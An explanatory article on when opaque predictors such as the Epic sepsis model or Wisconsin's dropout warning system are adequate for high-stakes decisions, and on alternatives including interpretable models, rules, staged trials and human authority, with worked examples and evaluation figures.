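# Alternatives to opaque predictors for high-stakes decisions

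## What opaque predictors are and what can replace them

An opaque predictor, or black box, is a model that forecasts an outcome in a way people cannot follow, because the calculation is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Hospitals use such models to estimate which patients will become seriously ill, and banks use them to estimate which borrowers will stop paying. The forecasts often inform high-stakes decisions, in which an error can kill people, harm their health, take away their liberty or livelihood, or cause major damage. The six main alternatives are interpretable models, rule-governed systems, models built on known causes or physical laws, hybrids, staged experiments, and arrangements that leave the decision to a person. An opaque predictor also remains an option where the evidence allows it.

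### From score to outcome

In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the most common kind of predictor as R(X) = E[Y | X]. X is what an organisation has on record about a person, Y is the outcome it cares about, and E[Y | X] is the average of Y among people with that record. When Y is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not, the average is a probability. For example, if 8 of every 100 patients with a certain record develop sepsis, R(X) for that record is 0.08. A real model estimates this average from past cases, and the estimate can be wrong.

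The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Made by the American health-records company Epic Systems, it turns a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other record entries into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. Suppose a hospital sets a threshold of 30 and a patient's score climbs from 22 to 41. The software labels the patient "high risk" and pages a nurse. A doctor then decides whether to take a blood culture, start antibiotics or wait. The outcome depends on the disease and on what the doctor did, so the score can affect it only by changing somebody's decision.

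The same chain runs through other fields, as the examples of Raji and colleagues show.

| Field | Record (X) | Decision | Outcome (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Credit history | Approve the loan? At what interest rate? | Default within two years |
| Health | Patient history, health records | Give a bed or early attention? | Sepsis |
| Education | Grades | Offer advising hours? Monitor attendance? | Dropping out within two years |
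| Criminal justice | Background, criminal record | Detain before trial? Offer support services? | Failure to appear for trial |

Any link can fail. For example, a nurse who has already received forty alerts that day may ignore a correct score. A failure mode is a specific way in which a component or system can go wrong.

A risk score also differs from an estimate of what an action would achieve. Baseline risk is the chance of the bad outcome if nobody acts, while the treatment effect is the difference between the outcome with the action and the outcome without it. Old records can mislead about treatment effects because of confounding, which occurs when something affects both the action and the outcome. For example, doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, who die most often, so the drugs look deadly in the data.

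### Complexity and secrecy

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or one whose owner does not disclose it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites another source of opacity from Burrell's work, technical illiteracy, which has more to do with the reader's training than with the model.

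Epic's product has been opaque in both ways. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, from 2018, as a proprietary logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, so a statistician who had the weights could follow it. The second version, from 2022, consists of gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. A person could not follow the whole model even with every tree printed out. Secrecy also depends on who is asking. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic shares full details of how it developed the second version with its customers, but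 these customers do not include patients.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, is the standard example of a secret predictor. Its owner publishes little about the formula. Rudin thought it was nonlinear, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite reconstructions that suggest it is close to a simple weighted sum. Outsiders cannot settle the matter unless the owner publishes the formula.

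### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow. Rudin gives an example in which an algorithm learned three rules from data for predicting arrest within two years. The rules predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. A defendant's lawyer can check the prediction by hand.

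A post-hoc explanation leaves the opaque model in place and applies a second method to its output. The best-known method, SHAP, divides the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4, and current medication subtracts 1, which together make up the 5-point difference. These contributions describe associations inside the model, so a doctor would be wrong to read them as causes of the patient's illness.

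Such an account can also be wrong about the model itself. Rudin argues for using interpretable models instead, partly because an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user may not know which cases those are. There is also no single agreed test of whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents the model's behaviour. One test keeps only the inputs that the explanation picks out and checks whether the score stays about the same. Another deletes those inputs and checks whether the score drops. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that the two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. This matters to American lenders because the law requires them to give the principal reasons when they refuse credit.

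### Where opaque predictors are in use

Predictors are common in medicine. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. By their weighted estimates, 70% of hospitals used AI to predict risks for inpatients, 59% to find high-risk outpatients and 41% to recommend treatments. The survey counted simpler statistical models as predictive AI, so these figures overstate the use of opaque ones. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 731 hospitals were running the second version of its sepsis model.

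Lenders use both old and new models to score credit. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes logistic-regression scorecards as still the default in regulated retail lending. European supervisors held workshops with 13 banks in 2025, and *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that those using AI for credit scoring relied mainly on models built from decision trees, which become opaque when a bank combines many of them. A few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some models reached their results. The sample is too small to represent the sector. According to the European Central Bank's annex on the workshops, *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the models generally supported human decisions, although banks often automated small retail loans.

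Most risk tools used in courts, by contrast, use older and simpler statistics, so where one is opaque, secrecy is a likelier reason than complexity. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whose review covers mostly American research, found only one deployed risk tool built with advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole.

Public agencies call many different kinds of system AI. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) classes Florida's benefits platform as hand-coded rules, and the Allegheny County tool in Pennsylvania, which scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect, as a readable logistic regression. Face recognition uses opaque models. So did a New York City chatbot, built on outside general-purpose models, which wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.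 The first thing to ask about a public "AI system" is therefore what sort of model it contains, if any.

### How predictors err

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure of a model when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

A more common measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wong and colleagues tested the second Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. An AUC of 0.82 means that a random encounter with sepsis scores higher than a random one without it 82% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for tools that courts use before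 trial.

AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores, so a model can have a high AUC and still be poorly calibrated. When a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 people given a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Dutta and colleagues warn that a sepsis score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts.

Once a hospital sets a threshold, errors take two forms. A false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not have the condition, and a missed case is a patient who has it and sets off no alert. The figures of Wong and colleagues for the University of Michigan, at a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 encounters:

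| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (41) | 25 caught | 16 missed |
| No sepsis (959) | 163 false alarms | 796 correctly left alone |

Only 25 of 188 alerts, or 13%, are right; the best of the four health systems reached 26%. The AUC of 0.82 is compatible with this many false alarms because sepsis is rare, so even a modest error rate among the many patients without sepsis produces more false alarms than there are true cases. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but raises more false alarms. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the flagged encounters were true cases. Choosing a threshold takes more than statistics because it depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. For this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats usefulness for the decision as something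 to measure separately from AUC and calibration.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was fitted on and the cases it is now used on. Padmanabhan and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays, which do not help at a hospital with different equipment. The first Epic sepsis model suggests how large the loss in performance can be. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a pooled AUC of 0.65 in external validations. Shift may not explain the whole drop. Wong and colleagues suspect that the model's use of antibiotics as an input and differences in how studies defined sepsis also contributed.

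### The six alternatives

Builders of an interpretable model still fit it to data, but they keep its form simple enough for a person to work through. For example, the Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, gives whole-number points for nine factors and adds them up.

In a rule-governed system, people write the rules rather than fitting them to data. The height limit at a fairground ride is one such rule, and benefits software may apply thousands. Readable rules can still be unfair. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses benefits after six months without work, even to women on maternity leave.

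A structure-grounded model takes its form from known causes or physical laws and uses data only to set its numerical values. Tide tables, for example, take the rhythms of the moon and sun from astronomy and use harbour readings to estimate how strongly the water there responds to each.

A hybrid joins a learned model to rules, a structure-grounded model, an interpretable model or human review. For example, a spam filter can learn from past mail but never block an address in the owner's contacts. Some hybrids use deferral, in which the model passes a case to another model or a person instead of deciding it.

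Staged experiments bring a system into use in steps, and the system must pass a test at each step before moving to the next. Learner drivers similarly take a theory test, then drive with an instructor, and then drive alone. Mass General Brigham took a first step of this kind when it ran the sepsis model and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians, before it considered clinical use.

With human-held authority, a named person makes the decision and can overrule the system. Having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. The ECB annex notes that at some banks the "human in the loop" only explained the credit decision to customers who asked, which left the system's decision unchanged.

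Four of the six alternatives are systems to build: interpretable models, rule-governed systems, structure-grounded models, and hybrids, which combine these with each other or with an opaque predictor. A staged experiment gathers evidence about a system that has been built, and human-held authority specifies who makes the decision. One hospital could therefore use nearly all six at once: a readable sepsis score, a written rule that certain blood results always trigger a call, a silent trial on two wards, and a doctor who gives the final order. The right mix depends on the evidence requirement, which is a written statement of what the hospital must know, and how surely, before it may make the decision in a given way.

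## Stating what evidence the decision needs

An evidence requirement starts by naming who makes the decision, what they can do, and which outcome they want to change. The outcome must be chosen carefully because organisations tend to predict whatever their records already contain. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes American healthcare programmes that offer extra care to the patients with the greatest medical need. Their software instead predicts future costs, because billing records contain costs. A very ill patient who rarely gets to see a doctor costs little, so a model can predict costs accurately and still fail to identify that patient's need.

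With the decision and the outcome on paper, five questions establish what else the organisation must know:

1. Is a forecast of the outcome enough?
2. If not, what effect does the action have, and on whom?
3. Does the order or timing of the steps matter?
4. Which ways of failing must the organisation know about in advance?
5. Must the person affected receive reasons that they can contest?

If a forecast is enough, the organisation can skip the question about effects. The questions about timing, failure and reasons apply in either case.

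### When a forecast is enough

The standard example, which Raji and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Kleinberg and co-authors, is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. An umbrella keeps its owner dry whenever it rains, and carrying one doesn't affect the weather. Last year's weather record is therefore enough to work out how often an umbrella would have helped, and each morning the owner only needs to know whether it will rain.

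A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would fare with and without it. Records show how some patients fared with the drug and how others fared without it, but never both outcomes for the same patient. A forecast that a patient will probably get worse does not establish whether the drug would help.

Liu, Raji and colleagues express the difference with a loss function, ℓ(D, Y), which gives the loss from making decision D when the outcome is Y. If D has no effect on Y, an analyst can use past cases to calculate the loss from every possible decision. If D changes Y, the loss depends on both Y(0), the outcome without the action, and Y(1), the outcome with it. Only one of these happens in each case, so the analyst has to estimate the other.

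Some social programmes come close to the decision to carry an umbrella, for which a forecast of rain is enough. In Los Angeles County, two university research groups used records from several public services to predict who would become homeless, so that the county could offer those people cash. A forecast is enough for this decision if the cash is so effective that differences between recipients hardly matter. That condition is a claim about the effect of an action, and it needs evidence.

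### Ranking by risk or by benefit

When help is scarce, an organisation needs a rule for who gets it. Raji and colleagues compare two rules, in which X is the person's record and t is a cut-off:

- **Risk rule:** act if E[Y(0) | X] > t
- **Benefit rule:** act if E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] > t

The risk rule selects people whose baseline risk is high, while the benefit rule selects people whose outcome the action would improve most. A high Y is bad in the risk rule, as when Y is 1 for a person who drops out, but good in the benefit rule, as when Y is a person's earnings. If Y marks a bad outcome, the benefit rule must be E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] > t, so that a fall in risk counts as a gain.

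Suppose that 1,000 people might benefit from a programme with 200 places, and that they fall into two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 |
| Risk of the bad outcome without help | 50% | 20% |
| Risk with help | 48% | 10% |
| Bad outcomes prevented per 100 places | 2 | 10 |

The risk rule gives all 200 places to Group A and prevents 200 × 0.02 = 4 bad outcomes. The benefit rule gives them all to Group B and prevents 200 × 0.10 = 20. A lottery would split the places about evenly and prevent 12 on average. In this example, ranking people by risk prevents fewer bad outcomes than a lottery, even though every risk estimate is correct.

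In practice too, a person's risk can be a poor guide to how much an intervention will help them. Liu, Raji and colleagues discuss a 2003 study by Black and co-authors of an American scheme that required unemployed people to attend job services and training if a model predicted they would stay on benefits longest. The model predicted better than other states' models, but the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

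A score fitted to old records may measure neither baseline risk nor the benefit of treatment. If a ward already gives antibiotics to most patients with certain symptoms, its records will show few deaths among them, and a model may rate such patients as low-risk even though they are low-risk only while the ward keeps treating them. Conversely, if a court introduces services that help defendants return for trial, a model fitted to earlier cases will overestimate their risk of not returning. The evidence requirement should therefore state what treatment people were receiving when the data were collected.

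### The case for helping the worst-off first

Some people would give the places to Group A even though the benefit rule prevents five times as many bad outcomes. Members of Group A have worse prospects, and on one common view of fairness, the worst-off should get help first, even when helping others would achieve more. But the risk rule is better only if preventing one bad outcome in Group A is worth more than preventing five in Group B.

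Public bodies sometimes choose this priority. In 2013 the US housing department required cities to assess homeless people in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. This priority also has a practical advantage, because baseline risk is much easier to estimate than benefit. But a risk score still needs evidence that it measures need. Many cities adopted a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to comply with the 2013 rule. After evaluations found that it could miss how vulnerable some people were, its developer announced that cities should phase it out.

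The moral argument is weaker when the action burdens the person it is applied to. Cook County, Illinois, used risk scores to recommend which defendants to place on supervised release before trial, which in that county meant electronic monitoring. Poor prospects don't give anyone a claim to be monitored. Liu, Raji and colleagues argue that anyone who believes higher-risk people warrant more scrutiny should defend that view on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

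An organisation that puts the worst-off first should also ask whether it is offering them the right help. A fall in risk from 50% to 48% suggests that Group A needs more intensive help. Whichever rule the organisation prefers, it should record its choice and the reason, because otherwise it may make that choice by default when it buys a ready-made risk score.

### Knowing which action to take

An organisation can often offer several kinds of help and must decide which one a person needs. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a college that wants its first-year students to return for a second year. Some students need financial aid, and others need maths tutoring. In the simplest version of the paper's model, a student returns only if both money and maths are in order, and the college can fix one problem per student.

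Suppose a college has 16 students, of whom a quarter lack money and a quarter lack maths, independently of each other. On average, nine have neither problem, three lack only money, three lack only maths, and one lacks both. The seven with a problem will leave if they get no help. A perfect forecast identifies these seven but not what each of them needs, so if the college tutors them all, it keeps just the three who lack only maths. A maths test is a worse forecast because it misses the three who lack only money, but tutoring the four students who fail it keeps the same three and takes four tutoring places instead of seven.

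A measurement is even better if it identifies students for whom one action is enough. Liu, Barocas and colleagues suggest that holding a Pell grant, a federal award for students in great financial need, comes close. Holders must also be in good academic standing, so more money is probably what they need.

They prove that, in general for this kind of model, even a perfect forecast of the outcome is the most useful single measurement only if one action works for everybody. Tutoring and financial aid, unlike the umbrella, don't work for everybody. The model is idealised, since each factor is simply good or bad and the college already knows how the factors produce the outcome. A real college would also have to find out how well its tutoring works.

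### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Wisconsin's public schools have used a Dropout Early Warning System since 2012. It combines more than 40 facts about each pupil, such as test scores, family income and school size, in an opaque predictor built from many decision trees. The predictor estimates each pupil's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the pupil low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors use the labels to decide which new pupils to look at first.

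Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. The model was good by the usual standards for predicting life outcomes. Its AUC was 0.80, and nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

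To test whether the warnings helped, the researchers used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. A pupil whose score falls just below the line gets the high-risk label, and a nearly identical pupil just above it gets the moderate-risk label. If the label leads to useful help, pupils just below the line should graduate at a higher rate than those just above it. Among 1,888 pupils close to the line, the high-risk label raised graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label, compared with the low-risk label, raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

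Both intervals include zero, so the warnings may have done nothing. They also include large benefits, since 5 points is about the gap in graduation rate between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The design measures the effect only for pupils near the cutoff, and the pupils at greatest risk are far from it. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to act on the warnings. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools in the Midwest found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

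The scores also ranked pupils unfairly. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White pupils had scores of around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. Since a low score means high risk, a school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would reach the White pupils sooner, although both groups needed help equally.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. Wisconsin's districts are so segregated by income and race that a pupil's school and district predict dropping out almost as well as the full set of facts. Five schools account for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. The researchers argue that directing help to pupils in such schools would have raised graduation at least as much as the individual scores did. Their argument depends on help working about equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. They also warn against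 applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site, that predicting at the level of schools or districts also offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University had a more encouraging result. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. University students differ from schoolchildren, so the two results do not conflict. The Georgia trial did, however, test the advice and the data together, and a school would need that kind of evidence before buying a warning system.

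### Accurate predictions that do harm

A prediction can also be accurate because acting on it helps make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to give it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the people it helps.

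Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-tumour patients and 40 of the fast-tumour patients survive for six months. Without radiotherapy, only 25 of the fast-tumour patients survive that long, so the new policy leads to 15 more deaths within six months. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to about 0.68, because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that things had improved.

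Whether a rising AUC is good or bad news depends on who received treatment before the model was introduced and who receives it now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze a simple case with two groups of patients, in which the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom the hospital now treats | Whom it treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
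| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. In the first row, a falling AUC is a good sign, because the hospital has treated high-risk patients effectively and brought their outcomes closer to everyone else's. Calibration can mislead in the same way. If a model predicts a 30% risk and the resulting treatment cuts it to 10%, the model will look badly calibrated because it led to effective treatment. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model that stays well calibrated before and after the hospital starts using it has had no effect on outcomes.

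The radiotherapy patients are hypothetical, but doctors do treat some people less aggressively because their outlook is poor. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer exists partly to spare such patients treatment that doctors expect to be futile. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling predictions without assuming extreme treatment effects. The evidence required for a model that guides treatment should therefore include results in patients, which neither a good AUC before launch nor a stable one afterwards can replace.

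### Better predictions or more places

Money spent on a model could instead pay for more of the help itself. Raji and colleagues cite recent work by Perdomo and by Fischer-Abaigar and co-authors, which found that measures such as expanding access can improve people's welfare more than making predictions more accurate.

The earlier example of 1,000 people shows how this can happen. Their risks are already known exactly, so a better risk model would prevent no further bad outcomes, while another 100 places for Group B would prevent 10. Ranking by risk would require 600 places to prevent the 20 bad outcomes that ranking by benefit prevents with 200. With 1,000 places, an organisation could help everyone and prevent 60 bad outcomes without ranking them.

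Whether a predictor is worth buying depends on which alternatives are possible and what they cost. A hospital cannot buy more donor livers, so choosing recipients well is one of the few things it can improve. A school district can usually hire another tutor, so before paying for a predictor, it should estimate what the same money would achieve if spent on tutors.

### Timing, failures and reasons

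Some decisions depend on the order of steps. When doctors suspect sepsis, they try to take a blood culture before giving antibiotics, because the drugs can kill the bacteria the culture is meant to detect. A single risk score cannot set that order. Timing also matters, since even an accurate alert is useless if it arrives after the doctor has started treatment. The requirement for a sepsis alert might therefore specify how long before treatment it must arrive, with later alerts counted as missed cases.

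The organisation needs to decide which failures it could not tolerate, however rare. An average such as the AUC can hide a fault that affects only a few patients. For example, if the link to the laboratory breaks and the software treats missing results as normal, the sickest patients may look healthy. Once engineers have listed the ways the system can fail, the requirement should name the intolerable ones and specify a test for each.

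Reasons matter most when a decision goes against someone, as when a lender refuses credit. A person can contest a reason if they can check the facts behind it and see how those facts led to the decision. An applicant who is told "Your income is below our limit of $30,000" can produce a payslip, but "Our model gave you a score of 41" gives them no such fact to check. Perdomo and colleagues similarly argue that an individual's "probability of dropout" is hard to explain to a family, whereas almost anyone can understand a decision to send more help to a struggling school. If people must be able to contest a decision, a post-hoc explanation is risky evidence because it may misdescribe what the model did.

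### Matching the evidence to the stakes

How sure an organisation must be of a model depends on how bad a wrong decision would be and how heavily the decision relies on the model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) combines both factors in a draft framework, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In seven steps, the company defines the question, defines the model's job, rates the risk, plans its tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate for that job.

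The framework uses four terms. The **question of interest** is the specific question or decision the model helps to address. The **context of use** is the model's exact role, including what other evidence the company will use alongside it. **Model influence** is the weight of the model's output compared with that other evidence. **Decision consequence** combines the severity and probability of a bad result from a wrong decision. Model influence and decision consequence together determine the model risk. The FDA illustrates them with two invented drugs.

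| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation for 24 hours? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone decides | The model checks images of every vial, and staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High: a life-threatening reaction could happen at home | High: a wrong volume could lead to medication errors |
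| Model risk | High | Medium |

For a high-risk model, the FDA expects stricter performance targets and may ask for full details of the model, its data and its training. For some low-risk models it may ask for very little. Another way to meet a demanding requirement is to lower the model risk without changing the model, as Drug B's manufacturer does by measuring some vials independently. A hospital could similarly have nurses check every patient at fixed times, whether or not the sepsis software raises an alert.

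The framework covers only drugs and excludes drug discovery, but other organisations can use its two ratings. They still have to ask the right question first, because a company could show that a model predicts side effects reliably without learning whether any treatment prevents them.

The guidance is not binding. The FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* describes it as a draft, as did *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a guide by the vendor IntuitionLabs that was updated in October 2026. In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart issued ten joint principles for AI in drug development, which also call for a risk-based approach (Al-Faruque, 2026, *EMA, FDA issue joint AI guiding principles for drug developers*). Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that changes in the FDA's leadership have since made the pace of its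 AI plans uncertain. A final version may be easier to find by also searching for "super intelligence", the term that FDA (2026) now uses for AI under an executive order.

### An example of a written requirement

A school district with 200 tutoring places might write its requirement as follows. The figures are illustrative, and each district would have to set its own.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
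| Decision | Which 200 of 1,000 new high-school pupils get weekly tutoring |
| Outcome | Graduation within four years |
| Priority | Greatest expected benefit; 40 places go to the pupils at highest risk regardless |
| Forecast | The score ranks pupils well in this district's schools, and pupils with equal risk get equal scores whatever their race |
| Effect | A trial here or in similar schools shows that tutoring raises graduation by at least 3 percentage points among the kinds of pupils whom the rule selects, with a 95% confidence interval above zero |
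| Alternative | The score prevents more dropouts than the same money spent on extra tutors |
| Timing | Schools receive the names before they set the autumn timetable |
| Failures | Pupils with missing records go to a counsellor and never count as low-risk by default |
| Reasons | Families can see the records behind a decision, correct them and ask for a new one |
| Stakes | High consequence, because a pupil without help may leave school; low influence, because counsellors review every pupil and can change the list; medium risk overall |

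Wisconsin's system would not meet this requirement on the published evidence. It ranks pupils well overall, but its scores differ by race among pupils at equal risk, and its effect on graduation may be zero. A district could still use the scores to choose pupils for a tutoring trial, which would supply the missing evidence about the effect.

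## Checking whether an opaque predictor is enough

If a decision needs only a forecast, an organisation can sometimes keep an opaque predictor and rely on tests of its performance. The case for this is strongest in recognition tasks, where the answer already exists and somebody can check it. For example, eye specialists can examine the same retinal photographs as a program that looks for diabetic eye disease, and count its mistakes. If next year's patients and cameras resemble this year's, that count remains a good guide to the program's accuracy, and seeing inside the program would add little.

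*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* applies this reasoning to a harder case. The Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes, collects such sparse data that many different pictures of a black hole would fit them, and nobody can check those pictures against the black hole directly. The paper argues that astronomers can still trust an opaque learned algorithm if other methods provide independent checks on its results, and that they then have little need for an interpretable one. Sepsis alerts are harder to check because experts define sepsis differently and doctors change the outcome by treating it.

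### Medicine's other black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still do not know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also acted on plausible theories that turned out to be false. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that it did not.

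London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless another benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy. If an opaque model finds 90 of 100 tumours and a readable one finds 85, choosing the readable model leaves five more tumours undetected.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that a correct finding helps a patient only if a doctor acts on it. People often reject a program's advice even after watching it perform well, especially when they find the program opaque. Suppose, in an invented example, that an opaque model produces correct findings for 90 of 100 patients and a readable model for 85. If doctors act on 70% of the opaque model's correct findings and 80% of the readable model's, 63 patients are treated with the opaque model and 68 with the readable one. Doctors might also act on a readable model's mistakes, however. Hatherley and colleagues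 accept that opaque models could benefit patients substantially, and object only to always putting accuracy first. Both sides can therefore settle a particular case by measuring what happens to patients when doctors use each model.

Critics also dispute the comparison with drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the objection that drug trial results usually carry over to other settings, whereas a model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* instead compares models to X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because somebody has to control the ways they can fail. The objection about other hospitals is a reason to test every model, including readable ones, where it will be used. The X-ray comparison is a better argument for understanding the model,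 although training users in the model's known limits would meet part of the need.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the sepsis model that Epic released in 2018, although outsiders had done little to test it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. As Liu, Raji and colleagues note, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all inpatients. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so the results for every 1,000 stays were roughly these:

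| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (66) | 22 caught | 44 missed |
| No sepsis (934) | 159 false alarms | 775 correctly left alone |

Only 12% of the alerts were correct, and the AUC was 0.63. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to about 17 of the 22 patients the model correctly flagged. The alerts therefore identified only about five patients whose treatment was late, or one for every 38 alerts.

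Epic's own figures were better partly because the company identified sepsis from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. Later research, which the university describes in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

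This history partly supports London's argument. Testing revealed that the 2018 model missed two-thirds of cases, which publishing its secret weights would not have done. But a list of its inputs would have shown that it relied on antibiotic orders, which partly reflected what doctors already suspected.

### Five checks before relying on a score

Epic's 2022 version is better than the old one. Wong and colleagues found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 for it at four health systems. The old version's AUCs at the same systems were 0.65 to 0.84. Evaluations of the new version also illustrate the checks a buyer should make.

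The buyer should first test the model on its own patients rather than the developer's, which is called external validation. Staff should not see the scores during the test, so that the scores cannot affect treatment. Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of cases, so a hospital cannot safely copy another hospital's threshold.

The test should also count alerts as staff would receive them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis model on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals in the Boston area. The AUC was 0.86 when they used one score per stay, taking the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if it never did. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours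 of each hourly prediction, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Tufts had not refitted the model to its own patients, and doing so would probably have helped. At sites that had refitted it, Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they checked individual scores against the next 12 hours.

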